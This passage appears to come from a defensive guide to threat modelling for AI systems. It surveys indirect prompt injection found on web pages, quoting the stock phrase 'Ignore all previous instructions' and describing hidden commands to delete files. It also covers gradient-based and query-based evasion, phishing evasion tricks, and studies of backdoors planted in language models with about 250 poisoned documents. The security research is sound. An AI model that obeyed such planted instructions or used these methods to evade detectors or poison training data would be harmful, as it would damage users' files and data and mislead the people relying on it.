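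Google's *AI threats in the wild* (2026) also used Common Crawl. The researchers searched for typical phrases, had a Gemini model judge whether each passage seemed out of place, and reviewed the results by hand. They found pranks, attempts to promote businesses, attempts to keep AI agents away, and helpful guidance, such as a request that summaries include certain context. One site was set up to lure AI agents to a page that never finishes loading.

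The few attempts to steal data were unsophisticated, and most of the commands to delete a user's files looked like pranks or experiments by individual site owners. But the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gives no totals, so this could mean a rise from 100 to 132, which would hardly matter to most owners, or from 10,000 to 13,200.

Unit 42 at Palo Alto Networks found a more hostile mix in data from the company's own security monitoring. The largest category was still irrelevant output, at 28.6%. Commands to destroy data made up 14.2%, attempts to get past AI content moderation 9.5%, the promotion of malicious sites in search results 8.1%, and unauthorised payments 6.2%. One page advertised "military glasses" at a fake discount and contained 24 attempts to make an AI advertisement checker approve it. The researchers knew of no confirmed case in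 which such an attack had worked on a checker in real use.

### What the scans miss

Common Crawl leaves out most social media, pages behind a log-in, and sites whose owners ask crawlers to stay away. Those owners may be especially likely to write hostile messages to AI companies, so the two Common Crawl studies could underestimate how common that motive is. The studies could also miss attacks by serious criminals, who can show the hidden text only to the AI agents they want to attack and show everyone else a harmless page.

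Phrase lists miss commands that are worded unexpectedly, and Khodayari and colleagues warn that their list also misses commands in other languages and in text inside images. None of the three investigations has a category for political persuasion. The investigations would also miss the Pravda network's articles, which can mislead a model without giving it any instruction.

Palo Alto Networks doesn't report how many pages its percentages describe or how it collected those pages. A security company's monitoring may well capture more criminal pages than a general archive does. The samples differ. In the Palo Alto data, 37.8% of the instructions were in plain view, while Khodayari and colleagues found 87% of theirs hidden. But both studies include a request to print the word "cabbage" five million times, so they overlap, and adding their counts would be a mistake.

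Sources also disagree somewhat about who is behind the instructions. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that neither Google nor the security company Forcepoint found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, but Forcepoint thought identical wording on several domains pointed to organised tools. Forcepoint's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* examines only ten examples, found by searching for stock phrases. Khodayari and colleagues found even more repetition, with 54 templates covering 95% of their collection, and still saw no proof of coordination. Repetition can also come from people copying jokes and protest messages from each other.

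### Reading intent from text

The text of an instruction usually shows the author's goal (what the model is supposed to do), but it is much less reliable evidence of the author's motive (what the author would gain).

The most common template in the study by Khodayari and colleagues is "Ignore all previous instructions" followed by a request for random numbers. They classify nonsense output as an offensive aim. But one version adds that anyone who trains a model on the site gives up all their intellectual property, and they classify that version as data protection. This suggests that at least some people who used the shorter version were also protesting against scrapers.

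Destructive commands are just as ambiguous. Palo Alto Networks found a page that told AI programs to stop scraping, delete every file on the computer and run a command that would crash it. The company rates severity by the harm an instruction would do if a model obeyed, so it rated this page "critical" and rates ordinary anti-scraping messages "low". The site's owner may still have wanted the same thing as the people who write those messages. Google's researchers, who paid more attention to sophistication, thought similar commands unlikely to succeed. Their view is compatible with the "critical" rating, which doesn't measure likelihood.

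Intent is clearer when the text names someone who would benefit, as in the recommendation and payment attacks on assistants and agents. Examples include instructions to rate one job candidate ten out of ten or to send money to a particular account. Even then, the author may be a researcher running an experiment or someone playing a joke. A team that finds such text should record the goal as a fact and the motive as a guess, with any evidence about the motive, such as whether the payment account is real and whether the same text appears on other sites.

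## What attackers know, can reach and can afford

An attacker with a motive also needs a means of attack. A threat model should therefore state how much each attacker knows about the machine-learning model, what they can read or change, how many inputs they can submit, and how far they can alter an input before it stops serving their purpose.

### Knowledge of the model

A white-box attacker knows all of a model's internals, including its parameters. A black-box attacker knows none of them and sees at most the model's outputs. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge, and might know which public model a company started from but not how the company trained it further.

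Full knowledge is valuable mainly because it lets the attacker compute a gradient. A gradient is a list that gives, for each number in an input, how much the model's output would change if that number rose slightly. Suppose a very simple spam filter scores each email as

score = 3*a* + 2*b* − *c*

where *a* is the number of times the word "free" appears, *b* is the number of links, and *c* is the number of the recipient's colleagues the email mentions. The filter blocks anything that scores above 5. An email with two uses of "free", one link and one colleague scores 7. The gradient is (3, 2, −1), so deleting one "free" lowers the score by 3, more than any other single change, and the email gets through with a score of 4.

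A model that classifies photographs has thousands of inputs, at least one for each pixel, and its gradient differs from photograph to photograph. The attacker computes how each pixel affects the model's error, changes every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the error, and repeats. This takes little compute for anyone who has the parameters. Developers train the model with much the same calculation, but they adjust the parameters instead of the pixels.

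The terms "white-box", "grey-box" and "black-box" are imprecise. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 88 research papers and found that some white-box attackers knew the training data and others didn't. One paper's grey-box attacker knew as much as another's white-box attacker. The papers also often left unclear whether the "box" was the model or the whole system around it. An attacker may know every parameter of a face recognition model without knowing how the app crops and resizes a photograph before passing it to the model.

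Apruzzese and colleagues recommend that researchers drop the terms and instead describe the attacker's knowledge of each component as "perfect", "limited" or "zero", and specify whether the attacker can read it or write to it. The terms are still useful as shorthand, but a threat model needs this detail. For example, an analyst might write that a customer of the shop's support assistant can download the underlying model, has never seen the shop's instructions or refund rules, and can send messages but not edit orders.

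### Query budgets and training data

A query budget is the number of inputs an attacker can submit before cost or detection stops them. If the shop closes an account after 20 suspicious messages and a new account costs 50p, an attacker must open 50 accounts, at a total cost of £25, to submit 1,000 queries.

A black-box attacker can estimate a gradient by querying the model. They submit an image, submit it again with one pixel slightly brighter, compare the model's scores, and repeat this for every pixel. A black-and-white photograph 100 pixels square has 10,000 pixels, so a single step takes 10,001 queries. Better methods often need between 100 and 1,000 queries for the whole attack. The attacker can also train a substitute model on the original's outputs and use the substitute's gradients to make an image that may also fool the original.

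The detail in each answer matters as much as the number of queries. A score such as "83% likely to be fraud" shows the attacker whether a tiny change to the input helped, whereas a bare "refused" usually stays the same. Some systems give the attacker no answer. Apruzzese and colleagues call a system "invisible" if ordinary users can't tell whether it did anything, or when, or why. A spammer whose post gets no clicks may not know whether a filter hid it or readers ignored it.

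Attackers also have different degrees of control over training data. They might be able to read the data, add examples, change existing ones or change only the labels. The shop's customers can add conversations but can't edit anyone else's. Researchers have usually described this control as a share of the training data, such as 0.1% or 10%.

### The changes an attacker can make

In much of the research on evasion, the attacker receives an image *x* with correct label *y* and looks for a change *δ* that makes the model's error *L* as large as possible:

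maximise *L*(*x* + *δ*, *y*), subject to ‖*δ*‖ ≤ *ε*

Here ‖*δ*‖ is the size of the change, measured across all the pixels, and *ε* is a limit that usually keeps the change hard to see. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) found that well over fifty papers on defences followed these rules. They then asked which real attackers would have to follow them, and distinguished five sets of changes an attacker might be able to make.

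| Set of changes | What limits the attacker | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable | Nobody may be able to tell the new input from the original | No compelling example found |
| Content-preserving | The original content must survive | A pirate streams a boxing match and crops the picture to evade a copyright filter |
| Non-suspicious | The input must look real to a person | Someone banned from a building walks past cameras and guards in disguise |
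| Content-constrained | The input must carry some message or function | Spam must still advertise; malicious software must still run |
| Unconstrained | Nothing | A thief tries to unlock a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face |

Viewers of a pirated boxing match will put up with an obviously cropped picture. Spammers have even more freedom than the pirates because they design their images from scratch and don't have to stay close to an original.

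Researchers often use the example of an attacker who subtly alters a stop sign so that a self-driving car misreads it. Gilmer and colleagues point out that this attacker could knock the sign over instead, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. The car has to cope with missing signs anyway, because the wind blows them down. Patterned glasses might fool a face scanner at a checkpoint, but a good mask could also fool the guard.

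The size limit is also a poor measure of what people notice. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel counts as a large change because it alters most of the pixel values, but hardly anyone would see the difference.

Subtlety can still help an attacker deny what they did or keep using a trick for longer. For example, most instructions hidden in web pages are invisible to human visitors. But nobody compares the page with an earlier version, so it only has to look normal. Similarly, the clinic that alters a scan to deceive an insurer would need an indistinguishable change only if the insurer had the original scan, and then the insurer could give the original to the model.

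### What outsiders can reach in practice

In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) asked 271 people who work on AI systems in industry what a third party, meaning anyone, could reach.

| Part of the system | Open to third parties | Closed |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 6.6% | 71.6% |
| The model itself | 7.7% | 75.5% |
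| Inputs (sending queries) | 39.5% | 48.1% |
| Outputs | 49.1% | 37% |

The most common arrangement, which 32.8% of respondents reported, let outsiders send queries and see the outputs but reach nothing else. Another 25.1% gave outsiders no access at all. Only 4.1% of the systems met the conditions for white-box evasion, compared with 34.6% for black-box evasion.

Grosse and colleagues also compared the number of queries respondents allow with the number that published attacks need.

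| Queries | Systems that allow this many | Black-box evasion papers that need this many | Model extraction papers that need this many |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – | – |
| Under 100 | 15.5% | 2 | 5 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 | 9 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 | 16 |
| Over 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 | 10 |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | – | – |

Most papers study the middle of the range, where there are few real systems. Their results apply more widely, because an attack that needs 1,000 queries also works on a system that allows more. Such an attack could reach about 24% of systems (the sum of the last three rows). One that needed only a handful of queries could reach up to 44%, so research on reducing the number of queries is still worthwhile.

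The assumptions about poisoning looked more generous to the attacker. Of 17 poisoning papers, 16 assumed that the attacker could alter at least 10% of the training data. About 30% of respondents took no training data from public sources, and another 20% took less than 10% of it from them.

However, at least 42% of the respondents who said that outsiders couldn't reach their training data got some of it from public sources, where someone could alter it before the company collected it. Almost half of all respondents further trained another organisation's model, so an attacker could plant a backdoor in that model without touching the company's data.

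The survey's figures may also understate what a paying customer can do, because Grosse and colleagues grouped clients with employees rather than third parties. They collected the answers between April and July 2023 and left out people who said they worked only with tools such as ChatGPT, so the results describe the fraud filters and image classifiers of that time much better than today's agents.

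### Looking for attackers who compute gradients

An attacker with access to a gradient won't necessarily use it. Apruzzese and colleagues, who included staff from Meta and two security companies, looked for real attackers who used gradients.

Apruzzese and colleagues started by searching the AI Incident Database, which held more than 1,600 reports in August 2022. The term "evasion" returned two results and "adversarial machine learning" returned six. In a 2023 talk with the same title as their paper, they said they had found no evidence of a real incident involving gradients.

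The researchers then studied the commercial phishing detector whose uncertain cases showed attackers cropping and blurring images. In July 2022 the detector processed hundreds of thousands of pages and marked 9,174 as uncertain. Most of the uncertain pages they examined were just unlike the training data, for example because a company had changed its logo. The other 100 looked like deliberate evasion.

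| Trick | Pages (out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Company name in a different style | 25 |
| Blurred logo | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
| No company name | 16 |
| No logo | 13 |
| A different logo | 12 |
| Stretched logo | 11 |
| Overlapping or repeated forms and images | 10 |
| Patterned background | 8 |
| Disguised log-in words, such as "Passwrd" | 6 |
| Masking | 3 |

Some pages used more than one trick. Phishers have used many of these methods for decades against software that reads text in images. Apruzzese and colleagues concede that they can't prove how someone made a particular page without asking them, but an attacker who only deleted the logo probably hadn't computed a gradient.

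Facebook's defence against spam suggests another reason for attackers to avoid gradients. A spammer there has to get past four layers:

1. **Automation:** is a program, rather than a person, doing this?
2. **Access:** did the account get its permission to post honestly, or is it fake or stolen?
3. **Activity:** does the account behave like a normal user, or does it post too fast and too widely?
4. **Application:** does the post itself contain something forbidden, such as nudity or hate speech?

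Research papers usually attack only a classifier like the ones in the fourth layer. A spammer who wanted to estimate that classifier's gradient by sending thousands of test posts would first have to get past the layer that blocks automated posting. When Facebook blocks a post, the spammer usually can't tell which layer caught it. Facebook might also respond differently to identical posts, deleting one, showing a puzzle after another, and leaving a third up while it watches the account. Apruzzese and colleagues don't report how much spam each layer stops, so the example illustrates why gradients would be difficult to use but doesn't measure how well the defence works.

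The researchers also studied a 2021 contest in which teams altered ten phishing pages to get them past seven detectors without changing how the pages looked. The detectors returned a probability for each page. Four teams got every page past every detector, and the organisers ranked them by the number of queries they had used.

| Place | Queries | People and time |
|---|---|---|
| First | 320 | Two scientists from the security firm Kaspersky, who finished on day 42, the last day |
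| Second | 343 | Finished on day 41 |
| Third | 608 | One person, who finished on day 12 |
| Fourth | 9,982 | Probably an automated attack with little human effort |

The winners relied on expert knowledge of how web pages work. They had planned to copy the detectors first but dropped the plan because copying takes many queries and a rival had used only a few hundred. If the organisers had ranked teams by hours of work, the winners might have chosen to copy the detectors. The number of queries is therefore an incomplete measure of the resources an attack requires.

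Researchers rarely measure what an attack costs. The review covered 88 papers from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. About 63% tested attacks or defences on images, and 20% used a real deployed system. Only three priced an attack in money. One gave the price of the projectors it used to fool an object detector with light, which started at a few hundred dollars. The other two calculated that their queries to commercial services would cost a few dollars. None of the three counted working time.

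### Should defenders prepare for simple tricks first?

In their talk, Apruzzese and colleagues say that a real attacker will choose the cheaper strategy and a real defender will prioritise the most likely threats. Their case studies suggest that simple tricks are cheaper than optimisation (using an algorithm to search for the best change to an input). If so, defenders should prepare for simple tricks first.

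The claim about attackers follows from the expected-gain calculation, at least for attackers who want money. It is less true for those who want credit, because a difficult method may impress others more. The easiest method can also change. If a bank blocks every cropped or blurred document, optimisation may become the easiest method left. The argument therefore supports preparing for simple tricks first, and then for more difficult methods.

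There is good evidence that simple tricks often take less effort. In a 2020 contest, the winner got 50 malicious programs past every detector by hiding each one inside another program. One of those detectors had stopped 77% of all submitted malware. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion about software that detects network intruders, especially if the software keeps changing. It cites Apruzzese and colleagues on how real attackers behave, so it isn't independent evidence on that point.

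The phishing contest is weaker evidence. If the person in third place worked for all 12 days at £200 a day, the labour cost £2,400. At 1p per query, the fourth team's 9,982 queries would have cost about £100, plus the time to write a script. Automation could easily have been the cheaper method against a detector that allowed unlimited queries. (Both prices are invented.)

Optimised attacks may also go unnoticed. The AI Incident Database contains only incidents that people noticed and reported, and the phishing sample leaves out any page that evaded the detector completely. This is a serious gap, and Apruzzese and colleagues admit in their slides that they "cannot prove it (yet)". A company could reduce the gap by examining phishing pages that victims reported after the detector had passed them. The evidence shows that simple tricks are common, but it can't establish whether optimised attacks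 are rare until someone does this on a large scale.

Another objection is that many companies now build on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. An attacker can compute gradients on their own copy without using up a query budget or alerting the company. If the company has trained the model further, the attacker has gradients only for a closely related model, but an attack that works on that model may also work on the company's version. The survey's figure of 4.1% for white-box evasion probably misses much of this exposure, because respondents described access to their own models. An attacker with white-box access to the model still can't see the rest of the system, such as a limit on refunds.

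AI may also make optimisation cheaper. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, considers existing models capable enough to help attackers. The person who used AI agents against online retailers paid about $25 per completed scan. Attacks that rely on AI services will get cheaper if those services do.

Cheap AI may help attackers more with the engineering around a gradient-based attack than with computing the gradient. In a 2022 exchange that Apruzzese and colleagues reproduce, Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security firm Sophos, said engineering was the expensive part of such an attack. An attacker needs a tool that produces many different malicious files with no common feature for defenders to block. Programming agents can now do much of this kind of work. They also make simple tricks easier, such as cropping a thousand logos or rewording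 a thousand messages, so optimisation won't necessarily become the easier choice. But a threat model shouldn't rule out optimisation only because it was too much work in 2022.

Simple tricks may not deserve attention first, even if they are cheaper and more common, because harm matters too. If simple tricks cost the shop £20 a week in false refunds, but one optimised message could expose every customer's address, the shop might reasonably deal with the optimised message first.

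Many researchers prefer to test defences against the strongest possible attacker, one who knows the defence and has plenty of computing power. They do this because a defence can look excellent against weak attackers and fail as soon as someone designs an attack for it. This is a good way to find out whether a defence works, but it doesn't show which defence a company should buy first.

The two approaches are easier to reconcile if a team considers access and knowledge of the defence separately. If the company really does keep the parameters private, the team can reasonably assume that an attacker can only send queries. Assuming that the attacker will never learn how the defence works is much riskier, because employees leave, documents leak and attackers experiment. The shop should therefore limit its imagined customer to a realistic number of queries but assume that the customer knows its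 refund rules.

### How 250 documents changed the assumptions about poisoning

Assumptions about access that look realistic can also be wrong. Researchers used to assume that poisoning a language model required control over a fixed share of its training data, often 0.1%. Larger models train on more text, so they seemed harder to poison. A model with 13 billion parameters might train on 260 billion tokens, and 0.1% of that is about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each.

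Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data. Each document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. They wanted the models to write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

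They measured success by perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. A rise of 50 after the trigger meant noticeably worse text. With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, while 100 documents were not enough at any size. The largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this didn't protect them, possibly because larger models learn more from each example. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training tokens.

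The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share when Souly and colleagues fine-tuned existing models. In one experiment, they taught a Llama model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success. A company that trains on 100,000 customer conversations therefore can't assume that a few hundred planted ones are too few to matter.

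This weakens one of the survey's criticisms of research. A company that took 2% of its data from public websites might have seemed safe from attacks that required 10%, but 2% of a large dataset can easily include 250 documents. The comparison is rough, because most of the systems in the survey were probably not language models.

Souly and colleagues tested only fairly simple behaviours and no model above 13 billion parameters. They didn't test whether backdoors planted during the first stage of training would survive post-training, when developers teach a model to be helpful and refuse harmful requests. In a separate experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

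The attacker also has to get the documents into the training data. Anthropic considers this the main obstacle, more than the number of documents, and notes that someone who could guarantee that one web page would be included could make that page longer. Developers may filter out pages of gibberish, though a more useful backdoor might need less conspicuous text.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) tested whether backdoors survive clean post-training in models with 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters, and one of its two backdoor designs did. An attack counted as successful if the attacker's output appeared at least once in 32 attempts. The models almost never produced that output without the trigger. The poisoned text made up 0.1% of the training data, so the experiment doesn't show that a backdoor from only 250 documents would survive.

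A team that trains a language model on public text should therefore record how many documents an outsider could add and what share of the data they would make up. A team that downloads a finished model should ask whether the supplier checked the training data.

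## Ranking threats by likelihood and harm

A team that has worked out who might attack its system, why and how usually has more threats than it can test or defend against, so it has to rank them by likelihood and harm. It can place each threat on a high-medium-low grid, estimate the expected financial loss, or compute a score from a formula.

| Method | What it needs | What goes wrong when nobody has counted attacks |
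|---|---|---|
| Grid | A rough band for likelihood and another for harm | People choose the likelihood band by feel, and the finished grid hides how unsure they were |
| Expected loss | A yearly frequency and an average cost | The result can change a hundredfold with the guess |
| Computed score | Answers about the system, and a formula | The formula uses something else in place of frequency, such as how often an attack works in a laboratory |

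### The grid

A risk matrix is a grid with likelihood along one side, harm along the other, and a priority in each cell. Julian Talbot (2018) considers these grids very effective for getting quick results in a workshop, but warns that inexperienced or biased people can produce misleading ratings with them.

Some errors come from the grid itself. Suppose a shop rates a threat's likelihood "medium" if it has a 10% to 50% chance of happening in a year, and its harm "medium" if the damage would be between £1,000 and £100,000.

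| Threat | Chance in a year | Harm | Place on the grid | Chance × harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11% | £2,000 | Medium likelihood, medium harm | £220 |
| B | 45% | £95,000 | Medium likelihood, medium harm | £42,750 |
| C | 9% | £90,000 | Low likelihood, medium harm | £8,100 |

The grid puts A and B in the same cell, although B's expected loss is almost 200 times A's. It also ranks C below A, although C's expected loss is 37 times A's. Cox (2008) showed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* that if someone picks two hazards at random, a typical grid may put them in a clear and correct order less than one time in ten.

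Cox also showed that a grid can be worse than random guessing if likely threats tend to be mild and unlikely ones severe. Suppose likelihood and harm are each scored from 0 to 1, with each scale split into "low" and "high" at 0.5, and the two scores always add up to 0.75. A threat with likelihood 0.6 and harm 0.15 is high on one scale, so the grid ranks it above a threat with likelihood 0.4 and harm 0.35, which is low on both. But likelihood times harm is 0.09 for the first threat and 0.14 for the second, so the order is wrong. The grid makes this mistake every time it ranks one of these threats above another, and random guessing would get half of those pairs right.

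Mixtures of frequent, minor risks and rare, severe ones are common, as the blog Eight to Late (2009) points out. For example, customers may get the shop's support assistant to write a rude poem every week, while hardly anyone will extract the whole order database. Narrower bands would help only if the team knew the likelihoods. Otherwise, one engineer may use "low" to mean once a year and another may use it to mean once a century.

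### Expected loss in money

The second method multiplies two estimates:

expected yearly loss = successful attacks per year × average harm per attack

If false refunds cost the shop £20 a week, the expected loss is £1,040 a year, which the owner can compare with the price of a control. Rare attacks are harder to rank. Suppose a leak of every customer's address would cost £500,000, and the team's estimates of its likelihood range from 0.1% to 10% a year. The expected loss is then between £500 and £50,000 a year, so the leak could rank below the false refunds or far above them.

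*Cyber risk quantification for adversarial machine learning attacks* (Malik, Muthalagu and colleagues, 2026) uses Monte Carlo simulation to handle this uncertainty. A computer repeatedly picks a likelihood and a loss at random from distributions the analyst chose, multiplies them, and reports the spread of results. This conveys the uncertainty better than a single figure does, but the analyst still needs a basis for choosing the distributions.

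Sometimes the team can avoid estimating the frequency by working out where the ranking would change. The leak and the false refunds have equal expected losses if the leak's likelihood is £1,040 / £500,000, or about 0.2% a year. The team then only has to decide whether a leak is likely to happen more often than about once every 480 years.

### What the available counts are worth

Published counts vary widely even for ordinary cyberattacks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) cites a security company's figure of 1,925 attacks per organisation per week, and a UK government survey in which only 43% of businesses had noticed any breach or attack in a year. Both figures could be right if the company counts every automated scan as an attack. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) does not rate AI-enabled attacks on large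 financial firms because there is too little public evidence.

*Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) was an early attempt to count attacks on models and a smaller forerunner of the survey of 271 practitioners. The researchers recruited 139 unpaid participants through their own contacts and online communities, so the sample isn't random. The results also date from before most companies used language-model assistants.

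Of the 139 respondents, 24 (17.3%) said that someone had circumvented one of their AI-based systems or workflows, but only five described an attack on machine learning. Three described evasion, though two of these were image-recognition errors in autonomous vehicles that the respondents doubted were intentional. Two described poisoning, including a case in which a partner company's employees felt threatened by automation and stalled or sabotaged the labelling of training data. The remaining reports concerned data breaches and ordinary attacks such as stolen computing power, or were too vague to classify.

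About 17% of participants thought an attack in the next 12 months was likely or very likely, while half rated the likelihood low or very low. Grosse and colleagues also asked why people considered particular attacks irrelevant.

| Attack | Most common reasons for doubt (number of replies) |
|---|---|
| Poisoning | Outsiders can't reach the data (14); it doesn't apply to our use (9); no attacker would want to (8) |
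| Evasion | Outsiders can't reach the data (11); it doesn't apply to our use (10); no attacker would want to (7) |
| Membership inference | It doesn't apply to our use (10); the data aren't sensitive (9) |
| Model extraction | It doesn't apply to our use (13); outsiders can't query the model (7); it is too hard (4) |

Most of these reasons concern access and motive, which a team can check without knowing how often attacks occur. It should do so, because some of the reasons were mistaken. Five participants, for example, dismissed evasion with arguments about training data, which evasion doesn't involve. Worry is also a poor measure of likelihood. Participants who knew about attacks on machine learning worried about them more but were not significantly more likely to have experienced a circumvention. A few were even very concerned about an attack that the researchers had made up as a check.

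Newer surveys report much higher figures. According to Security Boulevard's *Survey Surfaces Rising Tide of Cyberattacks Involving AI* (2025), 26% of 3,001 security managers in the US and UK said their organisations had suffered data poisoning. The Cloud Security Alliance reports that 32% of organisations in a 2026 survey by the security company Darktrace had experienced prompt injection. Companies that sell security or compliance products commissioned both surveys, and respondents may count failed attempts or ordinary data errors as attacks. The 26% figure is especially hard to believe given the two poisoning reports among 139 practitioners and NIST's short list of documented cases.

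IBM (2025) found that 13% of organisations had suffered a breach of their AI models or applications, and IBM (2026) put the share above 20%. The 2026 figures come from 602 data breaches, according to Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report*, so they describe organisations that had already suffered a breach. An ordinary company therefore can't use 20% as its own yearly likelihood. IBM's figures are more useful for estimating harm. In the 2026 data, the average loss from a prompt injection incident was $5.89 million, although a small shop would have much less to lose.

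### How FRAME computes a score

*FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025) offers a way to rank attacks without counting them. It is for people who know their own system but not the research on attacks.

The owner completes a separate 33-question questionnaire for each attacker, such as a customer. Eleven questions are about how severe various kinds of harm would be, 18 are mostly about what the attacker knows and can access and what checks are in place, and four are about the model. FRAME converts the answers on severity and access to numbers between 0 and 1.

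For each attack *a* on a fixed list, FRAME multiplies the scores of all the factors the attack depends on:

*F*(*a*) = score₁ × score₂ × … × scoreₙ

The factors might include how easily the attacker can add training data and how much the model's answers reveal. One factor is how easily the attacker can submit an input, and FRAME calculates *F* separately for digital and physical inputs. It then takes logarithms, which reduce the gaps between scores, and rescales the results so that the least feasible attack gets 0 and the most feasible gets 1:

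*N*(*a*) = (log(*F*(*a*) + *ε*) − min) / (max − min)

Here *ε* is a small number used to avoid taking the logarithm of zero, and min and max are the lowest and highest logarithms among all the attacks on that system.

Next comes the success rate, *R*(*a*), from a database of published experiments. If no experiment matches the attack and the system exactly, FRAME relaxes the match step by step and takes a weighted average, with more weight on closer matches. The likelihood for each type of input is *L* = *N* × *R*, and FRAME combines the two types as if they were independent:

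*L*(*a*) = 1 − (1 − *L*_digital)(1 − *L*_physical)

The final score also uses the impact, *I*(*a*), which comes from the severity answers:

*S*(*a*) = min(10 × *L*(*a*) × *I*(*a*), 10)

Separate rules give impossible attacks a score of zero. For example, an attack that needs the model's confidence scores gets zero if outsiders can see only the model's decisions.

Suppose the shop uses a model to decide which product reviews appear first, and the chosen attacker posts fake reviews. In an evasion attack, the attacker rewords a review until it reaches the top. In a backdoor attack, the attacker plants reviews in the training data so that the model later favours any review containing a certain phrase. Both attacks are purely digital. Suppose also that *F* ranges from 0.001 to 1 across the full list of attacks and that *ε* is too small to matter.

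| Step | Evasion | Backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Factor scores (invented) | 0.5 × 0.8 × 1 | 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 1 |
| Feasibility, *F* | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| After logarithm and rescaling, *N* | 0.87 | 0.67 |
| Success rate, *R* (invented) | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Likelihood, *L* | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| Impact, *I* (invented) | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Final score, *S* | 2.6 | 4.8 |

Evasion is initially four times as feasible as the backdoor, but taking the logarithm reduces this ratio to 1.3. The backdoor ranks first because it succeeds more often and does more harm.

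### The trial on six systems

Shapira and colleagues tried FRAME on six systems that organisations were already using. Developers and researchers who worked on each system completed the questionnaire, then said whether they agreed that the top-ranked attacks were the most serious. Three specialists in attacks on machine learning also jointly rated the results.

| System | Chosen attacker | Top-ranked attack | Score | Specialists' accuracy rating |
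|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking product reviews | Someone posing as a buyer | Evasion | 5.984 | 9/10 |
| Detecting malicious email | An outsider who sends emails | Evasion | 7.48 | 9/10 |
| Directing mobile-network traffic | Malicious devices on the network | Backdoor | 7.0 | 10/10 |
| Choosing product images | A seller | Evasion | 7.48 | 8/10 |
| Choosing satellite beams | Infected devices | Evasion | 7.389 | 10/10 |
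| Ranking product search results | A seller | Evasion | 5.984 | 8/10 |

The specialists gave FRAME's rankings an average accuracy rating of 9 out of 10, and the developers broadly agreed with all six. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the specialists saw FRAME's output before rating it and may have accepted any reasonable list. The developers were partly judging their own answers, since they had already told FRAME which harms were severe. Evasion also came first in five of the six systems, so a rule that always put it first would have done nearly as well. A better test would have the specialists rank the attacks before seeing FRAME's list, or compare the list with attacks that later happened.

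### Weak points in FRAME

The printed impact formula is almost certainly wrong. It multiplies together one minus each severity score:

*I*(*a*) = (1 − severity₁) × (1 − severity₂) × …

For severities of 0.8 and 0.5, the printed formula gives an impact of 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, and a more severe attack would get an even lower impact. According to the accompanying text, impact should rise with severity. Subtracting the product from one gives 0.9, and this result does rise with severity. The choice of formula can reverse a ranking, as in the shop's example, where the printed formula would cut the backdoor's score from 4.8 to 1.2 and leave evasion at 2.6.

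Judging by the published scores, the software seems to use a different formula from the one printed in the paper. Since likelihood can't exceed 1, a score of 7.48 requires an impact of at least 0.748. Under the printed formula, an evasion attack with that score would need a severity of about 0.25 or less, yet the email system's developers stressed how severe it would be. Shapira and colleagues released the paper on 24 August 2025, and no corrected version seems to have appeared.

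Because FRAME rescales within each system, an owner also can't use its scores to decide which of two systems is safer. The most feasible attack gets *N* = 1 however difficult it is. If the shop made every attack ten times less feasible, every logarithm would fall by the same amount and the scores would hardly change. Shapira and colleagues nevertheless suggest merging the lists for a system that contains several models and ordering the result by score.

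In the trial, two systems had the same top score of 7.48, and the other two shared a top score of 5.984. These matches may have arisen because FRAME treated emails, photographs and product descriptions alike. The lower score is exactly 0.8 times the higher one, which would follow if the top attack always had *N* = 1, FRAME used the same success rate of 74.8% for all four systems, and the owners gave severities of 0.8 or 1. The questionnaire answers are confidential, so outsiders can't check this explanation.

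The success rates are a doubtful guide. About 56% of the publications in the database concern computer vision, so a team with a fraud filter may get figures from attacks on photographs. A language model extracted the data from the papers, and a manual check of 50 records found an average accuracy of 0.8. Researchers also tend to publish attacks that work. Even a perfectly accurate success rate would only measure how often an attack works when someone tries it, and FRAME doesn't estimate how often anyone will try.

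No term measures what the attacker gains, either. The severity questions cover the owner's loss, so an attack that would earn a fraudster £50,000 can get the same score as one that would earn nothing. The team could correct for this by hand, lowering the rank of any attack with no plausible motive. The specialists also proposed correcting the scores with a question about query volume, because monitoring may catch an attacker who needs thousands of queries.

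The attack list also leaves out prompt injection, although the questionnaire offers "LLM" as a type of model, so FRAME can't rank one of the main threats to the shop's support assistant.

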